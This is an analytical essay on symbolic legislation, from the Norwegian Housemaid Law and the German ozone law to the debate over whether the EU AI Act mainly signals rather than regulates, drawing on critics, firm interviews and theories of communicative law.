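# Symbolic Legislation and the Charge That AI Laws Signal More Than They Regulate

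## What symbolic legislation is: the Housemaid Law and the theories built on it

Symbolic legislation is a term from the sociology of law for laws that have little of their official effect but serve other political or social ends. A statute can let a government show that it has acted, or let two parties end a dispute without either giving way, while changing almost nothing in practice. The term is usually a criticism, and *La legislación simbólica* (Ferraro, 2024) lists the fields in which legal scholars have applied it, including criminal laws on hate speech, irregular migration and corruption, and much environmental regulation. Critics of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, have made similar arguments, though few of them use the term. The idea goes back to a much narrower law, which limited the working hours of Norwegian housemaids.

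### The Housemaid Law

Norway's parliament passed the Housemaid Law in 1948, when the Nordic countries were building their welfare states. Hyden (2013) recounts in *Pioneers in Nordic Sociology of Law* that these countries relied more and more on statutes that named a goal and supplied the means of reaching it. Researchers can check whether the means in such a statute work. Vilhelm Aubert, a young Oslo lawyer who had recently spent two years studying social science in the United States, did so for the Housemaid Law with Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri. Their book, *En lov i søkelyset* ("A Law in Focus"), came out in 1952, and Norwegian scholars regard it as the country's first empirical study in the sociology of law.

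Vicente y Guerrero (2015) describes the study's design and main results in *Nacimiento y primeros pasos de la Sociología del Derecho en Noruega*. The researchers visited 233 Oslo households and used questionnaires to interview 218 housewives and 221 maids. The law capped a maid's working day at ten hours, including mealtimes. In about half the cases the household kept to the cap, and about a tenth of the maids worked twelve hours or more. Many of the women had heard of the law, but most housewives and maids did not know what was in it. When asked what had caused the recent changes in domestic servants' working conditions, 2% named the law.

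The finding that half complied probably overstates the law's effect. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, distinguishes between people who merely happen to do what a rule prescribes, those who do it while knowing of the rule, and those who do it because of the rule. A housewife who gave her maid a ten-hour day without knowing of the ten-hour limit belongs in the first group, and her conduct is no evidence that the law worked. The 2% figure also suggests that the law had little effect, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. People are poor judges of what has changed their habits, and a law can shift what counts as decent treatment without anyone tracing the shift to a statute. Interviews held after the law took effect also cannot establish how long maids had worked before it.

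Eckhoff and Sveri returned to the subject in an official report delivered in 1960, stressing that compliance was associated with knowledge of the rules. The authorities may therefore simply have publicised the law badly, which is a more ordinary explanation than the one that made the study famous.

### What the law did for the people who passed it

Aubert found that the law had failed, but he also analyzed it using the American sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between an institution's manifest function, which is its declared purpose, and its latent function, which is the unstated work it does. In Merton's best-known example, the Hopi rain ceremony brings no rain but helps hold a scattered people together by gathering them for a common activity. Ferraro credits Aubert as the first to apply the distinction to legislation. The manifest function of the Housemaid Law was to improve maids'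 working conditions. Its latent function, according to Vicente y Guerrero, was to put into solemn written form the ideals of social progress and equality that Norwegians held at the time.

In "Some Social Functions of Legislation", published in *Acta Sociologica* in 1966, Aubert extended the argument to the parliamentary debate, where members had defended the bill in two conflicting ways. Some said it recorded the good practice that already prevailed in most homes, which meant it hardly needed enforcing. Others said it was a serious labour reform that would change bad conditions, which would require enforcement. The penalty clause was compatible with both descriptions because it threatened punishment, as a labour law should, but left enforcement largely to the maid, who would have had to start a case against the household she worked in and often lived in.

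On this reading, weak enforcement made the agreement possible. If the bill had sent inspectors into homes, members who cared about privacy and the interests of housewives would have had strong reason to oppose it. If it had carried no penalty, the reformers could not have presented it as protection for workers. Because the bill included a penalty that few maids would ever invoke, the reformers could vote for the principle and their opponents could vote for a text that would leave most homes alone, but the maids, whose hours the law officially regulated, gained least.

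The argument is an inference from the debates and the drafting, and it does not require that lawmakers conspired. Merton reserved "latent" for effects that participants neither intend nor recognise, so a Norwegian reformer could have voted for the bill sincerely. Later writers often shift from latent functions to latent intentions, meaning purposes that lawmakers knew about and hid. That is a much stronger accusation and requires different evidence.

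Two American books of the same period widened the idea. Joseph Gusfield's *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) interpreted the campaign for Prohibition as a contest over status, in which the older Protestant middle class sought public recognition of its way of life, whether or not other people stopped drinking. Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) argued that regulation often reassures the unorganised public while organised interests get the tangible benefits.

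### Kindermann's three types

In 1988 the German legal scholar Harald Kindermann classified symbolic laws by their political function. Later writers still use his classification, and *Implications of Symbolic Legislation in the Legal System* takes it as the starting point for defining "symbolic".

Some symbolic laws affirm values. Two groups disagree about how people ought to live, and each wants the state to declare its side right. The standard example is Prohibition, as Gusfield described it. For its supporters, enactment was itself the victory, and they could enjoy it even where the police ignored violations.

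Other symbolic laws are alibi legislation, which lawmakers pass to show that the state can act when they lack the means to solve the problem, or the will to use them. Kindermann observed, in a passage that Ferraro quotes, that every crisis brings an immediate demand for a new law. Passing one takes the pressure off lawmakers and reassures the public that something is happening and that the system can cope. The German ozone law of 1995, which came after Kindermann's essay, has become the textbook case. A related but more devious practice is what the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor calls "legislative double-talk", where one text conveys different messages to different audiences. Marmor's example is a law on political donations that voters think tightens the rules but that makes donations harder to trace.

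The third type is the dilatory compromise, a law that both sides accept because it leaves their conflict undecided or its rules unenforced. Carl Schmitt had used a version of the phrase before Kindermann, in the 1920s, for clauses on church and school in the Weimar constitution whose wording let every party keep believing it had won. The Housemaid Law is the usual example of this type, although, unlike the Weimar clauses, its ten-hour rule was clear and its drafters postponed only the enforcement.

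The types overlap. The Housemaid Law also affirmed equality as a value, and the ozone law was also a compromise between voters and the car industry. A more serious problem is that a list of motives can't be used to recognise a symbolic law, because almost every statute affirms some value and contains some compromise, and every government likes to be seen acting.

### Newig's definition

The German environmental scholar Jens Newig proposed a test for symbolic legislation in *Symbolische Umweltgesetzgebung* (2003). He rates a law's legal effectiveness, meaning how far it achieves its official aims, and its political effectiveness, meaning how far it brings its makers benefits such as public approval or relief from pressure to act. He bases both ratings on what was foreseeable when the lawmakers voted. He calls a law symbolic when its legal effectiveness is low and its political effectiveness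 is high. Since both are matters of degree, a law can be more or less symbolic.

Each scale has objective and subjective indicators. The objective indicators of legal effectiveness come largely from the law's text and setting: whether the rules match the declared goal, whether the chosen measures could achieve it, whether anyone can enforce them, and whether the people concerned are likely to obey. The subjective indicators are what the lawmakers wanted and expected, which Newig tried to establish by interviewing politicians and officials. The political scale works the same way, and its main indicator is public pressure for action.

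To explain when such laws appear, Newig borrows from economics the assumption that politicians, voters and firms each pursue their own interests. In Ferraro's summary, the public must regard a problem as urgent, and either no statute could solve it or politicians must think the real solution isn't worth the short-term burden on voters at large or on an organised group whose support the government needs. Ordinary citizens cannot easily judge a bill's technical content, so they may mistake an ineffective law for a solution.

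### The ozone law

Ground-level ozone, which irritates the eyes and airways, forms in summer sunshine from nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, much of which come from traffic. By the early 1990s "summer smog" had become a public worry in Germany, and polls in 1993 and 1994 showed that about seven in ten Germans favoured traffic bans when ozone was high. The Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (1995), the environment committee's report on the bill, states that the bill's declared aim was to stop ozone peaks from growing further by keeping high-emission vehicles off the road. On paper this was well aimed, since cars without catalytic converters caused more than 80% of the exhaust pollution from passenger cars, according to the same report.

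The conditions for a ban were demanding. At least three measuring stations, more than 50 and less than 100 kilometres apart, had to record an hourly average of 240 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre on the same day, and the weather service had to forecast the same level for the next day. The ban would then run for 24 hours from six in the morning on the day after the announcement.

The exemptions covered low-emission vehicles, which followed from the aim, but also taxis, scheduled buses, ambulances, vehicles carrying severely disabled people, and vehicles that farms needed to keep production going or that carried live animals or perishable goods. Commuters could drive if they had no other reasonable way to get to work. The traffic authorities could exempt further groups, and could grant individual exemptions for an overriding private interest, such as keeping a factory running. The coalition's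 draft had named holidaymakers as a group the authorities might exempt. The committee removed that mention but kept the authorities' power to exempt further groups.

The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats had proposed a threshold of 270 micrograms. The Social Democrats and the post-communist PDS wanted 240, the Greens wanted 180, and the opposition also wanted speed limits and stricter exemptions. The committee moved to 240, which the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, lists as the smog-alarm threshold of the law that followed in July 1995. The coalition gave way on the threshold, the number that newspapers could print, but not on speed limits, which the car industry opposed because it feared they would set a precedent for a general motorway limit. The exemptions also stayed broad.

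A ban took effect three years later, on 12 August 1998. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reports that the ban's many exemptions made it ineffective.

Interviews that Newig held in 2000 and 2001, which Ferraro summarises, show that the politicians responsible for the law knew it would do nothing in practice. They had not wanted it to do anything, but felt they had to pass something to escape the pressure of public opinion. They were recalling events from about five years earlier, and may have preferred to look cynical rather than incompetent. But the list of exemptions dates from 1995, so anyone who read it then could have seen that the law would have no practical effect.

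The law also brought the political benefit, as press attention to ozone dropped after it passed. Newig thinks it unlikely that interest in ozone, a seasonal subject, would have faded anyway, because coverage fell abruptly, whereas attention to environmental problems normally declines slowly. A later article, *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, adds that the public was not purely a victim, because many citizens wanted clean air but also wanted to drive, and a ban full of exceptions spared them the choice.

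### Why a law that merely fails is not symbolic

Newig's definition excludes two kinds of ordinary failure. The first is a law that looked workable at the vote and then disappointed, because its prospective legal effectiveness was high. The second is a law that anyone could see would fail but that brought its makers no political advantage, which makes it a blunder. Conversely, a statute passed as a gesture can still count as symbolic if courts or officials unexpectedly give it real effect.

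Newig also examines the German waste law of 1994, which was meant to make firms and households avoid producing waste. It achieved almost as little as the ozone law, but Newig rates it as less symbolic, largely because its makers acted in good faith and believed it would help. A government under pressure to be seen acting can also pass a law that works, as West Germany did with its 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants. The ordinance was adopted at the height of the alarm over dying forests, when public pressure was at least as strong as in the ozone case. It set limits that plant operators had to meet, and sulphur emissions from West German power stations then fell steeply.

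Scholars still disagree about whether deception belongs in the definition. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control* treats it as essential, holding that a symbolic law cannot achieve its manifest purposes and that its latent purposes stay hidden. Fernández Blanco agrees that failure alone is not enough and that the law must also carry some further meaning that at least part of the community values, but she denies that anyone must have intended the combination. Her position seems easier to apply. A parliament has hundreds of members, and the Housemaid Law suggests that some of them can vote sincerely for a text that others accept because they expect it to have little effect, so a definition that requires deception has to settle whose state of mind counts. Without that requirement, however, calling a law symbolic is a milder charge, because it no longer accuses anyone of lying.

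Ferraro has a different objection, that definitions based on failure and deceit never explain the word "symbolic". He would define such laws by the secondary meaning they convey besides the rights and duties they create, but he concedes that nobody has yet found a convincing way to distinguish this meaning from the primary one. A definition that doesn't imply criticism would also make it easier to include the positive sense that Bart van Klink and other Dutch theorists have given the term, which they use for open norms that work more through debate than through threats.

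Fernández Blanco points out that few laws are entirely symbolic. More often, a law contains some symbolic provisions alongside others that have practical effects.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages over the following years. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rate creditworthiness or form part of a medical device, must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A lighter tier requires disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other uses face hardly any new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind the well-known chatbots, with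 extra duties for the most powerful. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models. Fines for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information.

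## The case that the EU AI Act is largely symbolic

Two legal scholars who worked on the EU's earlier, voluntary AI guidelines argue in detail that the Act will protect people much less than it promises. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the expert group that published those guidelines in 2019, and Karen Yeung was a member. In *The European Union's AI Act*, they ask whether the law offers only "a veneer of legal protection" and conclude that its principles will probably stay "primarily aspirational". They never call it symbolic legislation, and they praise the EU for imposing binding duties at all. Their argument amounts to a forecast of low legal effectiveness, in Newig's sense.

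Smuha and Yeung base the forecast on the Act's borrowing from EU product-safety law. Since 1985 the EU has regulated many industrial products by writing short "essential requirements" into law and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. For most products, the manufacturer then checks its own work and affixes the CE mark, which allows the product to be sold anywhere in the EU. Defenders of this approach usually say that firms understand their own systems better than any inspector could. Smuha and Yeung reply that it also gives firms much of the power to decide what the law means.

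### A hiring tool's route to market

The Act lists programs that rank job applicants as high-risk, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties that come with that label.

The provider first decides whether its tool is high-risk. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, every listed use was high-risk. The Council, which represents the national governments, added an opt-out in 2022, and the Parliament kept it. Under the current wording, given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may opt out if its system poses no significant risk of harm and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment.

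Smuha and Yeung treat the opt-out as a serious dilution, but they do not discuss one of its limits. A listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. A program that scores applicants on how well they would do a job seems to fit that definition, so its provider should not be able to opt out.

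The provider also makes the first judgement on that point. A firm could claim that its tool only prepares files for a recruiter and profiles nobody. It would have to write down its reasoning before selling the tool, register the tool in an EU database and show the reasoning to a national authority on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the registration duty, calling it crucial for public accountability, but reduced the information that firms must enter. Outsiders can therefore see that a firm has opted out, but no authority has to check whether it was right to do so.

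A provider that accepts that its tool is high-risk must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", a phrase that does not specify who judges. In practice the provider does, and Smuha and Yeung point out that rejected applicants, who bear the risk, might judge it very differently.

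They also find an ambiguity that remains in the amended text. A provider has to consider only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This could mean that the provider may ignore a risk it cannot design away, or that such a risk, if unacceptable, keeps the tool off the market. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, but until a court rules, the provider will choose which one to follow.

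Most firms will prefer to follow a harmonised standard rather than interpret such vague requirements alone, because a wrong guess exposes them to fines. The Commission has asked two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. A provider that follows them gains a legal presumption of compliance, so anyone who alleges a breach has to prove it. Smuha and Yeung conclude that these voluntary standards will in practice determine how much protection the Act gives.

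They doubt that the standards bodies can do this well. Large companies have the money and staff to dominate the committees, while most civil society groups have no experience of standards work. The committee members are mainly engineers and computer scientists. CENELEC's rules call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", which suits a measurable hazard such as a toxic chemical. But whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons, and courts settle such questions case by case. Neither the Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The Commission does check the standard against the Act before giving it legal force, but it does not check the hiring tool as part of that review.

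Next the provider assesses its tool, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool. For some biometric systems, the Act provides for an assessment by a notified body, a private certifier that a national authority has approved. The Act requires no outside assessment of the hiring tool, so it can reach employers before anyone outside the firm has examined it. Smuha and Yeung write that if the provider falsely declares that it followed a standard, nobody will know until an authority investigates.

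A national market surveillance authority can demand an AI system's documents and training data, and in exceptional cases its source code, and it can order the system off the market. According to Smuha and Yeung, it can evaluate a system only when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, but that reading may be too strict. The amended Act defines these authorities as the bodies that carry out the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which also provides for sample checks on products already on sale. An authority could probably ask for a hiring tool's paperwork without waiting for a complaint, but the Act sets no schedule of inspections.

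Bias is also hard to suspect in hiring, because a rejected applicant sees only one rejection. It shows up only across many applicants, whose scores the employer and perhaps the provider hold. Applicants may complain to the authority and ask the employer to explain the tool's part in a decision that significantly affected them. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. According to Smuha and Yeung, an ordinary company that buys the ranking tool has no such duty.

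### Toys and breast implants

The hiring tool's route shows where a careless or dishonest provider could get through, but not how many would. For that, Smuha and Yeung turn to toys, which the EU already regulates in this way. They cite a 2018 study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan that compared toy recalls in the EU, where makers can certify their own toys, with recalls in the United States, which requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Larson and Jordan concluded that self-assessment fails to keep non-compliant products off the market.

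The gap is large, but recalls are a poor measure of how many bad toys are on sale, because they also depend on how many toys the authorities test, how strict the limits are and how readily officials order a recall instead of a less public remedy. The brochure *Toy Safety in the EU* also says that either the manufacturer or a third party may carry out the verification, so the European system is not purely one of self-assessment.

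A high recall count is also weak support for the charge of symbolism, because a toy safety law that existed only on paper would produce no recalls. The European figures are compatible with weak checks before sale and energetic checks afterwards. Smuha and Yeung mention earlier studies that found higher rates of worker injury under self-assessment than under independent evaluation. Those studies would be better evidence, since injuries occur whether or not an inspector looks for them, but Smuha and Yeung give no details.

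An inspector can buy a doll and send it to a laboratory, but would need data, technical staff and probably the provider's cooperation to test a hiring tool for bias. If self-assessment lets through as many faulty AI systems as faulty toys, authorities will probably catch fewer of them, so a low number of withdrawals under the AI Act would not show that few systems are faulty. On the other hand, a provider can correct software after sale much more easily than a toymaker can alter a doll, and the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them.

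The other case is PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. About 40,000 women in France received them, and possibly ten times as many across Europe and the rest of the world. The implants carried the CE mark, and a reputable German notified body had certified them. EU law let manufacturers choose how they were inspected, and PIP chose a method in which the certifier audited the company's quality management system and did not have to inspect any implants.

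PIP involved an independent certifier rather than self-assessment, so it is in tension with the toy study's suggestion that independent checks are the cure. It is also a single fraud, and the EU has since replaced the law under which it happened with stricter rules. Still, it supports the narrower point that an audit of paperwork can miss a dangerous product, and the AI Act relies heavily on paperwork. Smuha and Yeung also cite a study of palm oil plantations in Indonesia, where auditors treated company documents as the best evidence and dismissed villagers' objections because the villagers had no documents of their own. Applicants who believe a ranking tool has wronged them could be in the same position.

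### Clarke's scores

Roger Clarke, an Australian technology consultant and visiting professor, has tried to quantify the Act's weakness. *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Clarke, 2026), a draft dated May, scores the Act against 16 criteria for a good regulatory regime. Six concern the process behind the rules and are worth up to five points each. The other ten concern the rules themselves and their outcomes and are worth up to seven each, for a maximum total of 100.

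In a January 2026 annex, *Application of the Regulatory Design and Evaluation Framework* (2026), Clarke gave the Act's bans 37%, its high-risk rules 30% and its transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes 24%. Clarke did not score the rules for general-purpose models, judging them too thin to count as a regulatory regime. The high-risk score covers only the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and leaves out products like medical devices that other EU laws also govern.

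The figures look more exact than they are. Clarke gave the high-risk rules a bare pass on process and less than 15% on everything else. If a bare pass means about half marks, the total is at most 26 points, not 30. The scores are one critic's opinion until others repeat the exercise. Clarke openly calls them subjective, says an objective score would be futile, and offers the method so that others can apply their own judgements.

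Clarke also applied the rules to twelve real or imagined uses of AI and found that eight escaped all of the Act's obligations. Clarke acknowledges choosing the cases to illustrate loopholes, so they show that loopholes exist but not what share of real systems would escape those obligations. One of the eight is a tool for diagnosing patients, which EU medical device law may well cover.

Some of the low marks also rest on debatable readings. The Act requires chatbot makers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Clarke interprets the Act's definition of an AI system so broadly that it would include a bakery's valuation program from 1951, and infers that any computer system is obviously AI and that providers can safely ignore the duty. This does not follow, because a customer who believes that a human is typing the replies would not find it obvious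 that they come from an AI system. Smuha and Yeung, by contrast, worry that the same definition leaves out older systems that follow fixed rules.

Clarke is more persuasive on explanations. A rejected applicant can ask the employer about the tool's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". Clarke argues that neither explains why the tool ranked that person low, and that without the reason no reviewer can tell whether the decision was fair. A court might interpret "main elements" more generously, but the wording could allow an employer to say little. Providers must supply information that helps explain a tool's output, but only "where applicable".

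Clarke concludes that the Act works as a promotional tool for dangerous technologies, with "bureaucratic camouflage obscuring its ineffectiveness". That comes close to calling it symbolic legislation, though Clarke does not use the term. Clarke also quotes a 2021 remark that comes closer, in which Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that a cynic might think the Commission cared more about the bans' rhetorical value than their practical effect. In Kindermann's scheme, that would make the bans a law that affirms values. But they attributed the view to a cynic, and they were discussing the first draft. The Parliament later added several bans, including one on emotion recognition at work and in schools.

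### Did lawmakers benefit, and did they know?

"Camouflage" implies an intent to hide something, but a law can be weak without any such intent. Clarke opens by asserting that the Commission developed the Act to placate public concern about AI, but cites no interview, internal document or parliamentary debate as evidence. The draft does cite a worldwide survey in which 70% of people said that AI needed regulation. The survey appeared in 2025, after the Act had passed, and it measures what the public wanted, not why officials acted.

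Smuha and Yeung give better evidence of pressure. They describe a growing public backlash against technology companies, intensified by the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the targeting of voters, and they say this backlash made ignoring public concern "politically untenable". The Commission first responded in 2018 by resisting new legislation and convening the expert group. In June 2019 that group called for legal safeguards, and a few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised a law.

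Under Newig's test, this public pressure counts as a sign of political benefit. But public pressure also led to West Germany's power-station limits, which worked. Newig checked whether the ozone law calmed the public, but neither Clarke nor Smuha and Yeung do so for the AI Act.

Clarke also thinks that the Act's real purpose is to promote AI, an aim stated openly in the Act. Under Article 1, its purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection. Self-assessment and a CE mark valid across the EU may serve the market aim well. Whether the Act is symbolic therefore depends on how well it protects people, which is also an official aim and the one that most of its provisions concern.

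Lobbying may also explain the weak provisions. Clarke quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that technology companies and national governments watered the Act down and says that France, Germany and Italy threatened to vote against it over the rules for general-purpose models. If so, the Act looks more like a dilatory compromise than alibi legislation, since it combines one side's principles with the other's exceptions. The lobbying also suggests that companies expected the original rules to cost them something.

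The best evidence that lawmakers could foresee the Act's weaknesses is that critics, including Smuha and Yeung, published objections to the enforcement system in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. Smuha and Yeung find the same flaws in the final text. Lawmakers had therefore heard the warnings, although they may not have believed them. The product-safety model had been in use for more than thirty years, and a legislator could sincerely have expected it to work for software. Newig had the ozone politicians' own admissions as evidence, whereas Clarke relies on texts and published studies, as do Smuha and Yeung. All three argue at length for the first half of Newig's definition, low legal effectiveness, but mostly assume that lawmakers benefited politically from the Act and knew how little it would do.

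## The case that the AI Act regulates, and that its signals do work

In *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), Joanna Bryson, who advised on the AI Act from its earliest stages, calls it "a rock-solid piece of legislation" that strengthens society's ability to regulate. She also defends the legitimacy of the process behind it against what she regards as misinformation.

A legitimate process does not guarantee an effective law. Norway's parliament adopted the Housemaid Law properly, but the law changed little. Bryson's case is stronger for the AI Act because the two laws are enforced differently. The Housemaid Law left it to the maid to start a case against her own household, whereas the AI Act lets public authorities demand documents, order a product off the market and fine its maker. These powers make the Act enforceable, at least in principle, so the most important evidence is whether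 it changes how firms behave.

### What firms say they have changed

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025, most of them video calls of 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers deliberately picked people from different fields, including banking, health care, carmaking and legal services, and spoke to civil society groups as well as small and large firms. The firms were mostly describing preparations, because the high-risk duties were not due to start until August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed those duties.

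Some companies had prepared a good deal for the Act. Empion, a human resources company, said it had analysed its risks, validated its systems thoroughly and built testing and transparency mechanisms into them. At Tiplu, a medical software firm, the head of compliance had spent about a year and a half working out with a machine-learning developer what the Act meant for the company. A small legal technology firm now had to put its products through an extra round of compliance and legal review during development. Larger companies reported formal compliance systems that spanned several departments, with managers overseeing them.

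The Act had also begun to affect what firms sell and buy. Some avoided high-risk systems even when it meant losing business. Customers' compliance officers were asking suppliers how they would handle the Act, and Tiplu had seen tenders that required a product to meet all laws that might apply, now or in the future. One civil society interviewee argued that the bans steer innovation because start-ups learn from them which products Europe does not want.

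This is already more than the ozone law achieved, but the evidence has limits. Empion's head of research also said documentation and similar measures had always been part of good engineering at the company. Under Fernández Blanco's distinction, work a firm would have done anyway is not an effect of the law. The German AI Association supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, and many interviewees spoke under their own names. A firm that had done nothing would have little reason to volunteer. Fifteen interviews also can't show what share of European firms has changed anything.

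The interviewees described the burden mainly in terms of staff and time. The chief executive of Zana Technologies, a digital health company, said a start-up making a high-risk device has to hire a regulatory officer on the same day as its chief technology officer. A manager at Jungheinrich, which makes forklifts, would rather register a system than maintain the "20 or 50 required documents".

Documentation was one of the burdens firms named most consistently. They also struggled to work out whether a system was high-risk and who was responsible once a company had modified someone else's general-purpose model. BMW pointed out that only the original developer can fulfil some duties, such as disclosing how well a model resists cyberattacks.

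Firms in regulated industries complained most about duplication. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with the risk-management rules that German banks already follow. Tiplu's head of compliance considered human oversight the only really new element.

### The complaint that the Act is too heavy

Other critics think the Act regulates far too much. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a 2025 blog essay from Silicon Continent, describes an American entrepreneur who was building a program that adapts lessons to each child but would not enter the European market because he believed such a product would soon be illegal there. The essay also quotes Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who wanted the EU to suspend the Act's high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks.

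By the essay's own account, however, the Act would not make the tutoring program illegal. It would classify the program as high-risk and ban only one feature, which infers pupils' emotions to adapt to their frustration. If the entrepreneur stayed away because he misunderstood this, the law affected him but did not give European children a safer product.

The essay's most damaging testimony, though, comes from Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission. He recalled that after ChatGPT appeared, with the terms of the Commission and Parliament about to end, everyone wanted to pass a law fast so they could say, "We are regulating this for you." That sounds like alibi legislation, and it is the kind of insider evidence that Clarke lacks. But Mazzini was explaining the late rush to add rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk categories date from his own 2021 draft.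 He also now doubts that AI technology should be regulated at all, and he complains that the haste produced a bad law, not that lawmakers expected it to do nothing.

The AI Act cannot be both empty and crushing for the same firm in the same respect, because a law that a firm can safely ignore does not stop it from launching a product. But the two complaints can both be true of different firms. Empion's head of research said that companies which take the Act seriously spend heavily on understanding it, while others ignore it because no authorities are enforcing it yet. In that case the Act burdens only the careful firms, which is roughly the reverse of what it should do.

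Both complaints can also be true of the same firm. If N26's estimate is right, the bank must document many of the same controls twice. That costs money, but its customers gain protection only from the requirements that are new.

### Why spending is not proof of protection

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this gap between effort and effect in US employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but said little about how employers had to comply. In "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" (1992), Edelman argued that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed that they were paying attention to the law. Such structures can make a firm look compliant without changing its conduct, which is known as symbolic compliance.

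Edelman and colleagues later analysed about a thousand federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had become more likely to defer to such structures, often without asking whether they worked. In effect, employers had helped define compliance. The AI Act could take a similar course, because it also combines vague requirements with extensive paperwork, and because the law itself will grant a presumption of compliance to firms that follow a harmonised standard.

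The interviews contain hints of this. A representative of an industrial engineering company described the temptation to meet certain basic requirements and assume that the penalties then can't be too severe, but called that the wrong approach. According to Hacker and colleagues, some firms also describe their products using distinctions that the Act does not recognise, which makes the products seem less exposed to it.

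Some compliance offices do more than signal compliance. In a 2006 article, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little to bring white women and Black employees into management, while making a specific person or committee responsible did much more. So the kind of measure matters more than the amount a firm spends. Empion's validation of its systems could plausibly catch a biased ranking, but a fiftieth document at Jungheinrich probably would not.

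### Law that works by persuasion

The argument so far assumes that a law works through duties and penalties. The Dutch legal theorist Bart van Klink instead treats a law's symbolic side as part of how it regulates. His *Legislation, Communication, and Authority* (2019) contrasts a positive sense of symbolic legislation with the usual negative one. In the positive sense, often called communicative legislation, a statute is meant to change how people think and act by persuading them.

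Schwitters (2016), in *How Law Matters*, explains how this is supposed to happen. The legislature writes an open norm, a general clause that expresses a value without spelling out what everyone must do. In a technical field it may have to, because it lacks the knowledge to write detailed rules. Officials, judges, experts and the people the law addresses then argue about what the clause requires in particular cases. Van Klink calls them an interpretive community, a term from literary theory.

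The law gives this community a shared vocabulary, and arguments that use it are harder to dismiss than ordinary opinions. An employer can dismiss a complaint that a pay rule is unfair more easily than a complaint that it is indirect discrimination. People who take part in these arguments should gradually become committed to the value behind the clause and act on it without anyone forcing them.

Van Klink developed this idea in a 1998 thesis on the Dutch law on equal treatment of men and women at work. Havinga's *Een man of een vrouw* traces the 1980 law to pressure from European directives, which aimed to bring more women into the labour market and open up occupations that few of them entered. The official text, *Wet gelijke behandeling van mannen en vrouwen* (Staatsblad, 1989), covers both direct and indirect distinctions between the sexes.

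A direct distinction, such as a job advertisement that asks for a man, is fairly easy to recognise. An indirect one is much more open to interpretation. A pension scheme that excludes part-time workers doesn't mention sex, but if most part-timers are women, it mainly hurts women, and someone has to decide whether the employer's reason is good enough. In the Netherlands, employers, employees, unions and courts argued over such questions, as did an equal treatment commission whose opinions were not binding. In *De sociale rechtsstaat voorbij* (Witteveen and van Klink, 2002), van Klink asks whether the statute is a symbolic or a communicative law, and titles the next section "Geen dode letter" ("not a dead letter").

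The case illustrates the mechanism but does little to prove it. Dutch women's employment rose strongly after 1980, but better education and the spread of part-time work also helped raise it, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. The statute is also an odd example of law that grows out of dialogue, because there was pressure from Brussels. The Dutch government later planned to make the equal-treatment rules better known, which suggests that many people were not yet taking part in that dialogue.

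Jansen (2019), in *De Omgevingswet*, offers a second Dutch example. The Crisis and Recovery Act had modest legal effects, but Jansen finds its symbolic effects were larger. He is more cautious about the later Environmental Planning Act and expects its legal changes to play only a small part in the cultural change the government wanted.

### Human oversight as an open norm

Van Klink developed this theory long before the AI Act existed, so applying it to the Act is an extrapolation. The human oversight rules are a good candidate for applying it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The employer or other user must assign the task to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.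 The Act does not specify how many scores a recruiter should check or how often she should disagree with the system.

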